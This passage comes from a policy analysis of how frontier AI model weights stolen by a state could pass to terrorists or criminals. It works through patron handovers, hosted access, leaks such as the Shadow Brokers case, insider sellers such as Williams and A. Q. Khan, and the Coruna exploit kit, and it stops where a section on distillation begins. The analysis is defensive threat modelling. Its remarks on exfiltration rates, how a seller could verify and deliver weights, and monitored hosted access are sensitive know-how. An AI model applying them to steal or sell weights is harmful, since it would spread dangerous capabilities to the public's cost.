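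The patron can't easily separate these cases when it gives away the file. Leah observed that a state can limit a proxy's power by supplying only conventional arms. Iran can likewise choose which missiles to send. But a general-purpose model's file contains both its knowledge of biology and its hacking skills, and the patron cannot know which the group will use in a year's time. The patron could try to train out the dangerous knowledge first, but that takes effort, and the group might undo it by altering the weights.

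These considerations make giving a group the file less attractive than sending it missiles, even though the file costs less and is harder to trace. The patron should become less reluctant as the model ages and exclusive access to it becomes worthless, but by then the group can download something similar. A patron that is losing a war might hand the model over sooner.

China, the state American officials most worry will steal models, may have its own reasons to keep powerful models away from armed groups, but its talks with the United States are weak evidence of what it would do with a stolen one. After talks in Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The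 official Chinese announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. In September the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but *Urgent* (2026), a short report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does not mention non-state actors. The stated aim of keeping models from such groups therefore comes from the American side.

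### What states have passed on so far

Kempkey and colleagues looked at how military abilities spread from wars to terrorists and criminals. They say this mainly happens when people travel to a war and learn there, or when a state deliberately equips and trains a proxy. Both routes provide practical knowledge that a download cannot, such as how to use a weapon while the enemy is trying to jam it. They conclude that human skill, rather than AI, has spread so far.

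One of their examples is Ukraine, which reportedly sent about 150 small drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group that overthrew Syria's government in 2024. This help seems to have played only a modest role, because the group had been making its own drones since 2019. Another example is the rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the rise came before those reports, and Kempkey and colleagues do not attribute it to that training.

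The closest parallel to a stolen model is captured technology. The United States reverse-engineered an Iranian Shahed drone and gave its version to its own forces rather than to a proxy. So far, analysts have only warned that Iran could reverse-engineer captured American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis and Hezbollah, which would be a case of a patron sharing an enemy's technology with armed groups.

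Kempkey and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that such transfers will make attempts at catastrophic terrorism more successful as AI advances. They call an increase in the harm from each attack a "realistic possibility", and think it unlikely that transfers will lead to more attempts, because better equipment doesn't give anyone a new motive. They rate their confidence that each increase will happen, but don't estimate its size. They also assume that armed groups already have access to capable AI, so their ratings can't be used to judge how likely a deliberate transfer of weights is.

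Their emphasis on skill suggests that a patron that wanted its proxy to benefit from a model would probably also send people who knew how to use it, as patrons do with missiles. These advisers would also give the patron some influence over what the group did with the model, at least while they were there.

### Letting the group use the model without giving it away

A patron could avoid most of the dangers of a handover by keeping the weights on its own servers. The group would use the model as a developer's ordinary customers do, and the patron could read the group's questions, block whole subjects such as biology, and close the account if the group chose a target the patron opposed. The group would not need expensive hardware or a machine-learning engineer, and it would have no copy of the weights to lose, sell or share with its allies.

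Hosting has drawbacks for both sides. The group would reveal its plans to a government whose interests differ from its own. The patron would be involved for as long as the group used the model, and months of network traffic would give foreign intelligence agencies more to intercept than a single delivery of a hard drive. The patron would also find it harder to blame a rogue officer for a service running on government machines. Banerjee notes that offering a stolen model through an online service would let the developer recognise it, but this applies mainly to services open to the public. To test a private one, the developer would need access, perhaps through an informant or a captured laptop.

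A state might keep the model and use it on the group's behalf. Its hackers could use the model to find a flaw and give the group a finished attack tool. The tool would stop working once the victims repaired the flaw, which limits the danger to the state. This would work less well for a long laboratory project, where the group would keep needing answers to new problems.

Hosted access does not count as onward transfer as defined earlier, because the weights never leave the state that stole them. The difference hardly matters to victims, and in either case the developer could have prevented the harm by stopping the original theft. But hosted access poses a smaller risk, because a patron can limit it to a few groups it trusts and to uses it can tolerate, whereas a copy of the weights can end up with anyone. If a state did decide to help a proxy with a stolen model, it seems more likely to provide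 hosted access or a finished tool than the weights, because it would get most of the same benefit with much less risk.

### States that commit the crimes themselves

Some governments would not need to give a stolen model to criminals because they already commit the same kinds of crime themselves. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. US prosecutors have also charged hackers working for the North Korean government over the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

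A state like this could use stolen weights itself to commit the sort of crime that a developer associates with gangs, without a handover that might fail or expose the state. The threat of retaliation is also a weaker deterrent, because North Korea is already under heavy sanctions and has nuclear weapons to discourage an attack. Its shortage of advanced chips would limit how widely it could use a large model, but a hacking team would need only a few servers.

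In 2017, US prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers and two criminal hackers over a breach of Yahoo that affected at least 500 million accounts. According to the indictment, the officers wanted information on journalists and officials, while one of the hackers used the same access to look for gift card and credit card numbers. A government that hired criminal hackers to work with a stolen model might let them use it for their own thefts as part of their pay.

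## Would a thief state guard its copy well enough?

A government that refused to share its stolen model could still lose it. An outsider might break into one of its servers, or an employee with a grudge might post the file online. Criminals go for whichever copy is easiest to reach, so even a fairly well-guarded copy would be a target if it were less secure than the developer's original.

### Why the copies would multiply

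A state steals a model to use it, and heavy use requires more copies because each server running it needs one. A spy agency with a few dozen analysts could manage with one or two servers. If the army, the police, weapons laboratories and the country's AI companies all wanted the model, the state would have to connect them to one central service or give each a copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that each site with a copy has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one site loses its copy that year is about 10% with five sites and about 33% with twenty. PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI risks, also points out that a leaker is harder to identify when more people have access. Someone tempted to leak the file would then have less reason to fear being caught.

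Some of those sites might belong to contractors, who do much of China's state hacking and may have other customers. In August 2026 the US government disrupted the systems of QTFY, a hacking group that serves the Chinese government "and others", according to *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026). *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that hackers linked to the company Integrity Technology Group stole emails in Southeast Asia and let third parties read them through a website. The third parties could have been government offices, so this isn't proof that a state's secrets reached outsiders. Still, a company that sells access to stolen emails might be tempted to sell access to a stolen model.

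Large data centres are another weak point because they serve so many users. In February 2026 an account called FlamingChina began offering data that it said came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which has more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. The dataset allegedly contained more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes). Yee writes in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* that CNN could not verify the claim, but several experts who looked at samples thought they were genuine. The alleged hacker told one of them that the breach happened through a compromised remote-access service and that copying the data took about six months.

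If that account is accurate, data left the centre at an average of more than 600 megabytes per second and nobody stopped it. At that rate, copying out a two-terabyte model would have taken less than an hour, compared with 23 days under the one-megabyte-per-second limit described earlier.

### Reasons to expect better security

Spy agencies know about these dangers, and their standard defence is compartmentalisation, which means letting each employee see only the secrets the job requires. A state could keep the weights on a few machines with no outside connection and have other agencies submit questions through a small trusted team. Anyone who leaked the weights would risk a long prison sentence or, in some countries, execution.

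The state would also have a strong motive to make this effort, because a leak would bring the harm from exposure that Banerjee describes. The motive would be strongest while the model was new, which is also when a criminal group would gain most from a copy.

It is hard to say how often agencies keep their secrets safe, because only the failures become public. Even rich and experienced agencies sometimes neglect their own rules. In 2016 a CIA programmer took a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017. The CIA's internal review found that the agency had not compartmented most of its sensitive cyber weapons, and that staff had shared administrators' passwords. It added that if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the CIA might still not have known.

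### The Shadow Brokers

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, suffered a more harmful leak at about the same time. Security researchers had named a very skilled team of hackers the Equation Group, and most researchers believe it is part of the NSA. On 13 August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted samples of Equation Group tools online and offered the rest to the highest bidder.

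The group released more material over the next eight months. On 8 April 2017 it posted the password to files it had put online the year before, partly in protest at an American missile strike on a Syrian airfield. The most harmful release, on 14 April, included EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Windows file sharing to break into computers over a network, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that let the intruder load more malicious software.

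The NSA had known about the flaw for years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch (a software update that repairs a flaw) on 14 March, a month before EternalBlue became public, which led some people to suspect that the NSA had warned the company. But many computer owners had not installed it. Within two weeks of the April leak, attackers had used the tools to infect more than 200,000 machines.

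WannaCry struck on 12 May, 28 days after the release and 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. EternalBlue let it spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It infected more than 300,000 computers and seriously disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Estimates of the damage run as high as $4 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced charges in 2018 against Park Jin Hyok, whom prosecutors accuse of belonging to a North Korean government hacking team.

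NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, could not use critical systems, including cardiology and radiology, for about a week. Estimates of the worldwide cost go up to $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. The leak does not account for all of this damage, because NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, which meant it could reach patched computers.

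American prosecutors blame governments for both attacks, so neither is an example of a state's tools reaching terrorists or criminals. But criminals did use the tools. While WannaCry was spreading, for example, some were using EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The case is good evidence that a well-funded agency can lose its most dangerous software to the whole world, but weaker evidence of how much damage gangs would do with it.

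Nobody has publicly established who took the tools. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked with the NSA's hacking unit, and prosecutors accused him of taking about 50 terabytes of data. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison. But the Shadow Brokers kept posting messages while he was in custody, and it is unclear whether their material came from him. Fifty terabytes would hold 25 two-terabyte models, so size alone would not stop an insider from carrying a model home.

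Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked agency surveillance documents in 2013, thought the circumstantial evidence suggested Russia was responsible. In 2019 Dave Aitel, who had also worked for the NSA, said that anything could still be true. If Russia was responsible, one government took another's secrets and then released them to everyone, including criminals, to make a political point. A stolen model could spread the same way if a rival state stole it from the first thief.

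### Chinese hackers had some of the tools first

A Chinese spying group called Buckeye had been using the DoublePulsar backdoor for a year before it became available for anyone to download in April 2017. Symantec's *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the American security company, dates the group's earliest known use of a version of the backdoor to an attack in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later Buckeye used the same tool to attack an educational institution in Belgium.

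Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools. The group may have watched an NSA attack and rebuilt them from captured network traffic. Symantec thinks the evidence fits this better than theft from a badly secured server or a leak by an insider. Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* found strong evidence that a second Chinese group, APT31, had the Equation Group's actual files for another Windows attack, not just a reconstruction.

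These two groups are the closest known parallel to a thief state, since both had a rival's secret software. There is no public evidence that either group lost it to criminals. Buckeye is also unlikely to have been the Shadow Brokers' source, because it seems to have had only a few of the tools they published.

However, somebody kept using Buckeye's tools after the group apparently stopped operating in mid-2017. The attacks continued until at least September 2018, by which time US prosecutors had charged three alleged members. Symantec suggests that Buckeye may have carried on with new software or passed some tools to an associated group. If it passed them on, a state's hackers shared a rival's stolen technology, but most likely with other spies.

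### What other state hackers have lost

Several other leaks since 2024 have exposed state hackers and the companies that work for them, but most of the material was paperwork rather than powerful tools. In February 2024 someone posted internal documents online from I-Soon, a Chinese company that worked for the police, the main civilian spy agency and the army, according to SentinelLabs' *Unmasking I-Soon* (2024). Two employees confirmed the leak, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported, and Chinese police began looking for the leaker. The files described hacking tools, and Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* (2024) drew on them to connect the company to several state-sponsored hacking groups.

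In November 2025 an unknown person uploaded more than 12,000 documents from KnownSec, another Chinese contractor. The documents reportedly included details of its hacking tools, which seem to have been fairly ordinary, according to Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*. The files were online so briefly that very few people downloaded them. The security company DomainTools could get only 65 of them for *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026). Posting a file does not guarantee that it will spread, though far more people would try to download a frontier model than a contractor's records.

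Compartmentalisation did not prevent a leak from APT35, or Charming Kitten, an Iranian hacking unit. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a military bureaucracy with specialised teams, attendance records and monthly performance reviews. In October 2025 someone posted the unit's internal documents on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They included stolen passwords and instructions for exploiting flaws in widely used software. Iran International could not establish where the upload came from (*Charming Kitten exposed*). After the leak, the unit left servers running and their passwords usable for weeks, according to DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4*.

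The case that most resembles onward transfer began when two hackers broke into a government hacker's computer. They copied files from it around 10 June 2025, then published an analysis, *APT Down* (Saber and cyb0rg, 2025), which told readers where to download them. The files contained source code for several of the hacker's backdoors. One manual included a warning not to use a backdoor for anything except its intended purpose, but the password for one of the hacker's servers was a simple pattern of neighbouring keyboard keys.

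The computer also held source code from the email system of South Korea's foreign ministry. So a state hacker had apparently stolen the ministry's software, and two people with no connection to either government then took it and shared it. A stolen model could leak the same way if its thieves kept a copy on a poorly protected work computer. Saber and cyb0rg believe the hacker works for North Korea. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* found signs of both North Korea and China, but either way the hacker was probably working for a government.

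These leaks involved contractors' records and one hacker's computer, which are easier to breach than a spy agency's most secure systems, so they don't show that a government's best-protected secrets are easy to steal. A sensible government might keep a stolen model away from both. But the people who steal a model handle it before anyone moves it to a secure system, and they may include contractors.

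### What happened when model weights leaked

In RAND's two examples of leaked models, from Meta and Mistral, the developer had given the weights to other people before the leak, so nobody needed to break into its systems.

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone shared them through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but a file shared this way has no central copy to delete. By 10 March a programmer had released free software that could run the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. Other volunteers soon adapted the model for their own purposes.

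An anonymous user released Mistral's model to the public in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The upload was a compressed version of an older model, somewhat less accurate than the original but easier to run. Enthusiasts converted it into other formats and combined it with other models within weeks.

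Both leaks are evidence that every additional holder adds risk. They are weaker evidence about how well a thief state would guard its copy, because neither researchers nor a customer's employees faced anything like the punishment for leaking a state secret. Many people also wanted the leaked models for harmless reasons and could run them on their own computers, whereas a frontier model would probably need rented servers.

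### Are hacking tools a fair comparison?

Hacking tools and model weights are both files that anyone can copy perfectly, and an agency needs similar precautions to guard them. But to use a hacking tool, an agency has to send at least part of it to the target's computer, where the victim may find it. Buckeye may have got NSA tools this way. A state can use a model for months while sending out only its output, such as answers or attack code. Nobody can recover the weights from that output, so in this respect a careful state could guard a model more easily than a hacking tool.

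A leaked hacking tool becomes less useful as people repair the flaw it depends on, and publicity speeds this up because everyone learns what to fix. Repairs can be slow, as they were for many of WannaCry's victims, but each one permanently protects a target from that tool. No patch can disable a stolen model. If defenders repair the flaws found with it, whoever holds it can use it to look for new ones, and the biological information it provides stays just as useful. A leaked model may therefore remain dangerous for longer than the leaked NSA tools did.

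A model's advantage still shrinks as others overtake it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants the model for. A state trying to catch up economically may care a great deal about having the newest model. A criminal group mainly needs one that is capable enough for its purpose, so a stolen copy keeps its extra value only until the exposure window closes.

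The delay between theft and leak is therefore crucial, and it has varied a lot in past cases. The newest KnownSec documents dated from 2023, about two years before they appeared online. The South Korean ministry's source code had files dated 1 April 2025 and was public by August. A model that leaked after two years would come too late to add much, but one that leaked after four or five months might not.

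## Could insiders in the thief state sell the model on?

Anyone selling a stolen model has a reason to hurry, because its price falls as free models catch up, whereas an accidental leak can come years after the theft. The buyer will also want the model enough to pay for it. A criminal group is therefore more likely to get a copy in time to benefit if an insider sells it than if the state loses it by accident.

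### Who could sell a stolen model, and how

The hackers who steal the weights, some of them perhaps contractors, have the first copy. The engineers who get the model running and the administrators who look after the servers and backups also have access. Senior officials may never handle the weights, but they can order someone else to copy them and discourage questions. Analysts who only query the model through a central service couldn't copy the weights.

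An engineer would probably be the most useful seller, because the buyer also needs working code to run the model. Before paying, the buyer would want proof that the model was genuine. The seller could let the buyer test it with a few difficult questions, but a fraudster could do the same with a good open-weight model. Either side might be dealing with an undercover agent. Since the seller keeps the original file, the buyer can't be sure of being the only customer.

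Getting the model out of a guarded building would be much harder than delivering it to a buyer. A 500-gigabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive or takes about 11 hours to send at 100 megabits per second.

Stolen weights have no known market price. Banerjee's guess of more than $100 million was for a government buyer, and a criminal gang would struggle to pay that. But an employee who paid nothing for the model could accept far less.

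### The executive who sold hacking tools

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into devices. According to Lawfare, Williams had previously worked for Australia's electronic spying agency. Over three years from 2022, he stole eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker.

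The court case shows unusually clearly how someone sells secret software. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed several written contracts, sent the components in encrypted form and took payment in cryptocurrency. The broker agreed to pay for the components and then for technical support. An engineer could sell a model on similar terms.

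American officials give different figures for the price of the tools. According to SecurityWeek, the State Department says the broker, Operation Zero, paid $1.3 million. The court ordered Williams to forfeit that amount along with a house and luxury goods. The US attorney said he sold the tools for "up to $4 million". The broker may have agreed in the contracts to pay more than it did.

Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. On the lower figure, he received less than 4% of that, or about $160,000 per component. At the same percentage, a $100 million model would sell for less than $4 million, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. Williams may not be typical, but his case shows that an insider may ask for only a small fraction of what the stolen software is worth to others.

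The broker also saved Williams from finding the final customers. Operation Zero openly advertises that it resells exploits, and has offered million-dollar rewards for ones that work against American software. It resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to a US Treasury statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The statement doesn't identify the user, who could be a spy agency or a criminal. Williams knew that the broker's customers included the Russian government, but he had no say in who else got the tools after he handed them over.

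Williams stole from the company that made the tools, so his case is at least as relevant to an AI developer's own staff as to employees of a thief state. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Some thief states would punish a seller far more harshly, which should deter many people. But Williams also had a great deal to lose and stole anyway, and his seniority gave him better access.

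### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan is a closer precedent, because he sold technology he had stolen for his own country. According to Laufer (2005), *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, Khan joined a Dutch engineering company in May 1972 that worked on centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Within a week he visited an advanced enrichment plant at Almelo. He had no clearance to be there, but his employers let him return many times.

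In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Later that year he got 16 days of unsupervised access to German centrifuge designs because the plant needed him to translate them. Dutch intelligence was already monitoring him because he had asked for technical information unrelated to his own projects. On 15 December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

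Pakistan gave Khan autonomous control of its enrichment programme the following July, and his laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American intelligence officials, who wanted to keep watching him, twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. In the mid-1980s he reportedly started ordering twice as many components as the programme needed so he could sell the rest. Western intelligence agencies apparently did not notice that he had become an exporter.

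Khan is believed to have made a centrifuge deal with Iran in 1987, and the first parts probably arrived around 1989. By 1995 he had reportedly shipped Iran more than 2,000 components and partly assembled machines. One of Khan's associates later said Iran paid about $3 million for parts of a more advanced centrifuge. Khan also seems to have offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, but the Iraqis are thought to have refused because they suspected a sting.

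Libya bought much more. From 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200, and in 2000 it ordered components for 10,000 advanced machines. In late 2001 or early 2002 it received blueprints for a nuclear weapon. Khan reportedly made more than $100 million from Libya alone. He probably also supplied North Korea in exchange for missile technology, though the dates and contents of those shipments are uncertain.

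The network began to collapse in October 2003, when the authorities intercepted a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya then gave up its weapons programme and told inspectors about its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Musharraf soon pardoned him. Christopher Clary called the network "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever" in a thesis described in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*.

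It is unclear how much of this Khan did on his own. Pakistan's government said he had acted without its knowledge, but military personnel went with him to North Korea, and Laufer points out that defence programmes were exempt from normal export controls. If the government approved the exchange with North Korea, it was a deliberate transfer by a state. If it didn't, the secrecy around the programme still made Khan's private business easier to hide. Secrecy around a stolen model could protect a dishonest official in the same way.

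### The warhead designs on the smugglers' computers

The best evidence that Khan sometimes acted against his government's wishes comes from Switzerland. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had worked with the network. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, describes more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files, including designs for nuclear weapons that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one whose design Libya had bought.

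Libya's blueprints were for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, whose design Pakistan had acquired in the early 1980s. Albright argues that this design was ideal for Khan to sell because it had no obvious link to Pakistan. KPBS (2008) reported that the Tinners' files were much riskier to sell because they matched a weapon Pakistan itself had developed in the late 1990s. Albright writes that Pakistani officials were genuinely shocked when they learned of the files.

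A stolen American model would be more like the Chinese design. If investigators found a copy, they could tell which company had made it, but not necessarily which government had stolen it or which official had sold it. Someone in a spy agency might therefore feel safer selling a stolen model than the agency's own software.

The files also show how hard it is to get digital secrets back. A senior official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, doubted that the Tinners had the only copies. Investigators could not determine whether anyone had bought the designs, according to Dawn. The Swiss government destroyed the files it had seized, but this did not remove any copies held elsewhere.

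All of the network's known customers were governments. There were questions about whether its members had offered help to terrorists in Afghanistan, but no sale to a terrorist group has come to light. Part of the reason is surely that few others could use what Khan sold. Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges involved about a million parts, and Libya would still have needed uranium, trained staff and somewhere to hide an industrial plant. A gang that bought a stolen model would need a rented server and someone who knew how to run the model, so the lack of known non-state customers for centrifuges is little reassurance about AI.

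### An iPhone hacking kit that reached criminals

Hacking tools need no industrial plant, and at least one powerful set has spread from spies to criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits, apparently named Coruna by its developers. The exploits combined into five complete methods of taking over an iPhone. Google's researchers saw three different groups use it during 2025:

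- In February, a surveillance company's customer used part of the kit in a highly targeted operation. Such companies usually sell to governments, but Google named neither the company nor its customer.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian spying group hid the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhone users.
- At the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China put the full kit on a large number of fake websites, mostly about finance. It attacked iPhone users regardless of where they were and searched their phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

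About ten months passed between Google's first sighting of the kit and the criminal campaign, but the kit was probably older. It worked on versions of iPhone software released up to December 2023, and Apple fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024. By the time the criminals used the kit, anyone with an up-to-date phone was safe from it. A stolen model of the same age would also have lost its lead over other models, but it could still have looked for new flaws.

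Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but thinks its spread points to an active market for second-hand exploits. An insider may have sold it, or a broker may have supplied several customers. Someone could also have copied parts of it from an infected website, as Google's researchers did. The criminals once used a test version that still contained the developers' internal names. This suggests they got the kit, directly or indirectly, from someone with access to the original files.

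*Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company iVerify called the campaign the first observed mass attack on iPhones. iVerify also saw similarities between the kit and earlier tools from developers linked to the US government. Similar code is weak evidence of who built the kit and no evidence of who sold it. But the case is good evidence that criminals can get tools once reserved for use against carefully chosen targets, even if the original owner never meant them to.

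### State hackers who moonlight

An insider could also make money from a stolen model without selling it. Symantec's February 2025 report *China-linked Espionage Tools Used in Ransomware Attacks* describes a November 2024 attack on a medium-sized software company in South Asia. The attacker encrypted the company's computers with RA World ransomware and demanded $2 million, or $1 million if the company paid within three days.

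The attacker used the same tools as a group that had been spying on governments in southeastern Europe and Southeast Asia since at least July 2024. The tools included a version of PlugX, a backdoor that isn't publicly available and that researchers associate only with Chinese spies. Many such groups share tools, so the tools alone don't prove that the same person was responsible for both.

Symantec thinks the most likely explanation is that someone, possibly acting alone, was trying to "make some money on the side using their employer's toolkit". Symantec inferred this without identifying the attacker. It considered whether the ransomware was meant to hide a spying operation, but the victim had little strategic value and the attacker left the spying tools easy to find. The attacker also spent time negotiating, which would be unnecessary if the ransom demand were only a distraction.

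Some evidence suggests the attack was more than a one-off private job. Another security company had linked RA World attacks to Bronze Starlight, a Chinese group with a history of using ransomware. The attacker may have belonged to a team that regularly mixed spying with extortion, perhaps with its superiors' knowledge.

An employee with access to a stolen model could similarly ask it to find a way into a company's network, then carry out the attack from home. As with hosted access, the weights would never leave the agency, but the victim would be no better off. The agency could catch the employee if it kept logs and someone checked them.

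### Did Aum Shinrikyo buy sarin instructions?

Aum Shinrikyo would be the clearest example of a terrorist group buying a state's weapons secrets, if the allegation were true. In April 1997 the cult's former intelligence chief, Yoshihiro Inoue, told a Tokyo court that it had obtained Russian instructions for making sarin. According to Deseret News' *Russian Helped Aum Shinri Kyo, Member Says*, he said the cult paid about $79,000 to Oleg Lobov, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, and could not have made the gas without this help.

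The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo data on sarin gas came from Russia* (1997) gives a more cautious version of the same testimony. Inoue said he learned of the papers when he heard that someone had stolen them from a follower's car. He had not worked on producing sarin and wasn't sure whether the manual had led to the gas used in Tokyo. But he described a payment of 10 million yen, roughly the same amount, to a senior Russian official at a meeting in France.

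Lobov told Russian prosecutors that he had not given the cult information or taken its money, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ex-Security Chief Denies Ties to Japanese Cult*. However, American investigators saw an official Japanese document recording meetings in 1992 between Lobov and the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. Lobov admitted meeting the cult but said it had taken advantage of his charitable nature.

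*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1995) lists press claims that Lobov received anywhere from $500,000 to $100 million. The wide range suggests that much of the reporting was rumour. The investigators could not confirm what kind of relationship he had with the cult.

How much the manual helped also depends on when it arrived. Inoue said that senior members examined it in April or May 1994, but the cult had already tried to kill a rival religious leader with sarin that March. If the manual had only just arrived then, it can't have been essential. The cult's former doctor, Ikuo Hayashi, testified that a member brought the plans to Japan two years before the subway attack, so in about March 1993. If so, they could have helped with the early work.

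Even then, the cult had other sources of expertise. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) describes its repeated efforts to recruit promising young scientists from leading Japanese institutions, who set up the weapons programmes. The sarin released in Tokyo was only about 30% pure. The cult also tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers in late 1994, which suggests that any instructions it had were not enough. The contacts with Lobov are well supported, but the sale is unproven, and the claim that the cult could not have made sarin without him is doubtful.

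Aum's other attempts to buy military hardware are better documented. Its construction minister, Kiyohide Hayakawa, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995, when the country was poor and its officials were often corrupt. The cult bought a military transport helicopter. Hayakawa wrote "how much is a nuclear warhead?" in his notes and listed several prices, though the Senate investigators could not tell whether he had discussed them with anyone. There is no sign that he got one. Evidently, a rich and determined group can look for a seller for years without finding everything it wants.

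Zanders also explains that terrorists struggle to hire outside experts because they have to work in secret. A government can hire a specialist for a few months to solve one problem, but a terrorist group must recruit the specialist and convince them that its cause is just. With a stolen model, the group would not have to win over a specialist or risk that person reporting it to the police. It might therefore value a model more than a criminal gang would, but it would probably find it harder to approach a seller.

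### How the cases compare

The table treats Khan's centrifuge business and the Tinners' files separately, because a digital design is much more like a stolen model.

| Case | What changed hands | Seller's motive | Time to transfer | Final recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's centrifuges | Stolen designs, parts and complete machines | Mostly money; missile technology from North Korea | About 12 years from leaving the Netherlands to the deal with Iran | Iran, Libya and probably North Korea |
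| The Tinners' files | Digital warhead designs | Probably money | A few years at most after Pakistan developed the weapon | Smugglers; later buyers, if any, unknown |
| Williams | Eight exploit components | Money | Thefts and sales within the same three years | A Russian broker, then at least one unidentified user |
| Coruna | 23 iPhone exploits | Unknown | About 10 months from first sighting to criminal use | Criminals operating from China |
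| RA World attack | Possibly nothing, if a spy used the tools privately | Probably money | About 4 months from the first known spying to the ransom demand | Probably one of the spies |
| Aum Shinrikyo (alleged) | Instructions for making sarin | Money | Unknown | A terrorist group |

No insider has been proven to have sold secrets to terrorists or criminals. Khan and Williams both sold secrets, but Khan's known customers were governments, and the final user of Williams's tools is unidentified. Coruna reached criminals, but perhaps not through an insider. The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that such sales don't happen, because a successful one would be hard to spot. Investigators learned most about Khan's sales after Libya confessed. Google could study Coruna because the criminals put it on public websites, but a gang using a stolen model on a private server would reveal much less.

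Khan's 12-year delay is a poor guide to how soon someone might sell a model. He had to build an industry before he had surplus parts to sell, whereas an engineer could copy a model on the day it arrived. The delay of months between spying and crime in the Coruna and RA World cases is probably a better guide. If a new model kept its lead over free ones for nine months, a similar delay could leave a criminal buyer several months of that lead or none.

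An insider willing to sell the model to a ransomware gang might still refuse to sell it to terrorists, out of conscience or because a mass killing would prompt a far more determined search for the seller. But after the first sale, the insider could no longer control who got the model, because the gang could copy it and sell the copies to anyone.

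## Could a stolen model's abilities spread through an openly released descendant?

A stolen model could also benefit criminals without anyone giving away, losing or selling the file. The thief state could let a domestic AI company use it to train a new model, which might have many of the same abilities. If the company then published the new model's weights, terrorists and criminals could download them.

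The method is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models. There is no public evidence that anyone has distilled a stolen frontier model. But American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models by sending them huge numbers of questions. These cases are the best available guide to how a stolen model's abilities might spread this way.

### How distillation works

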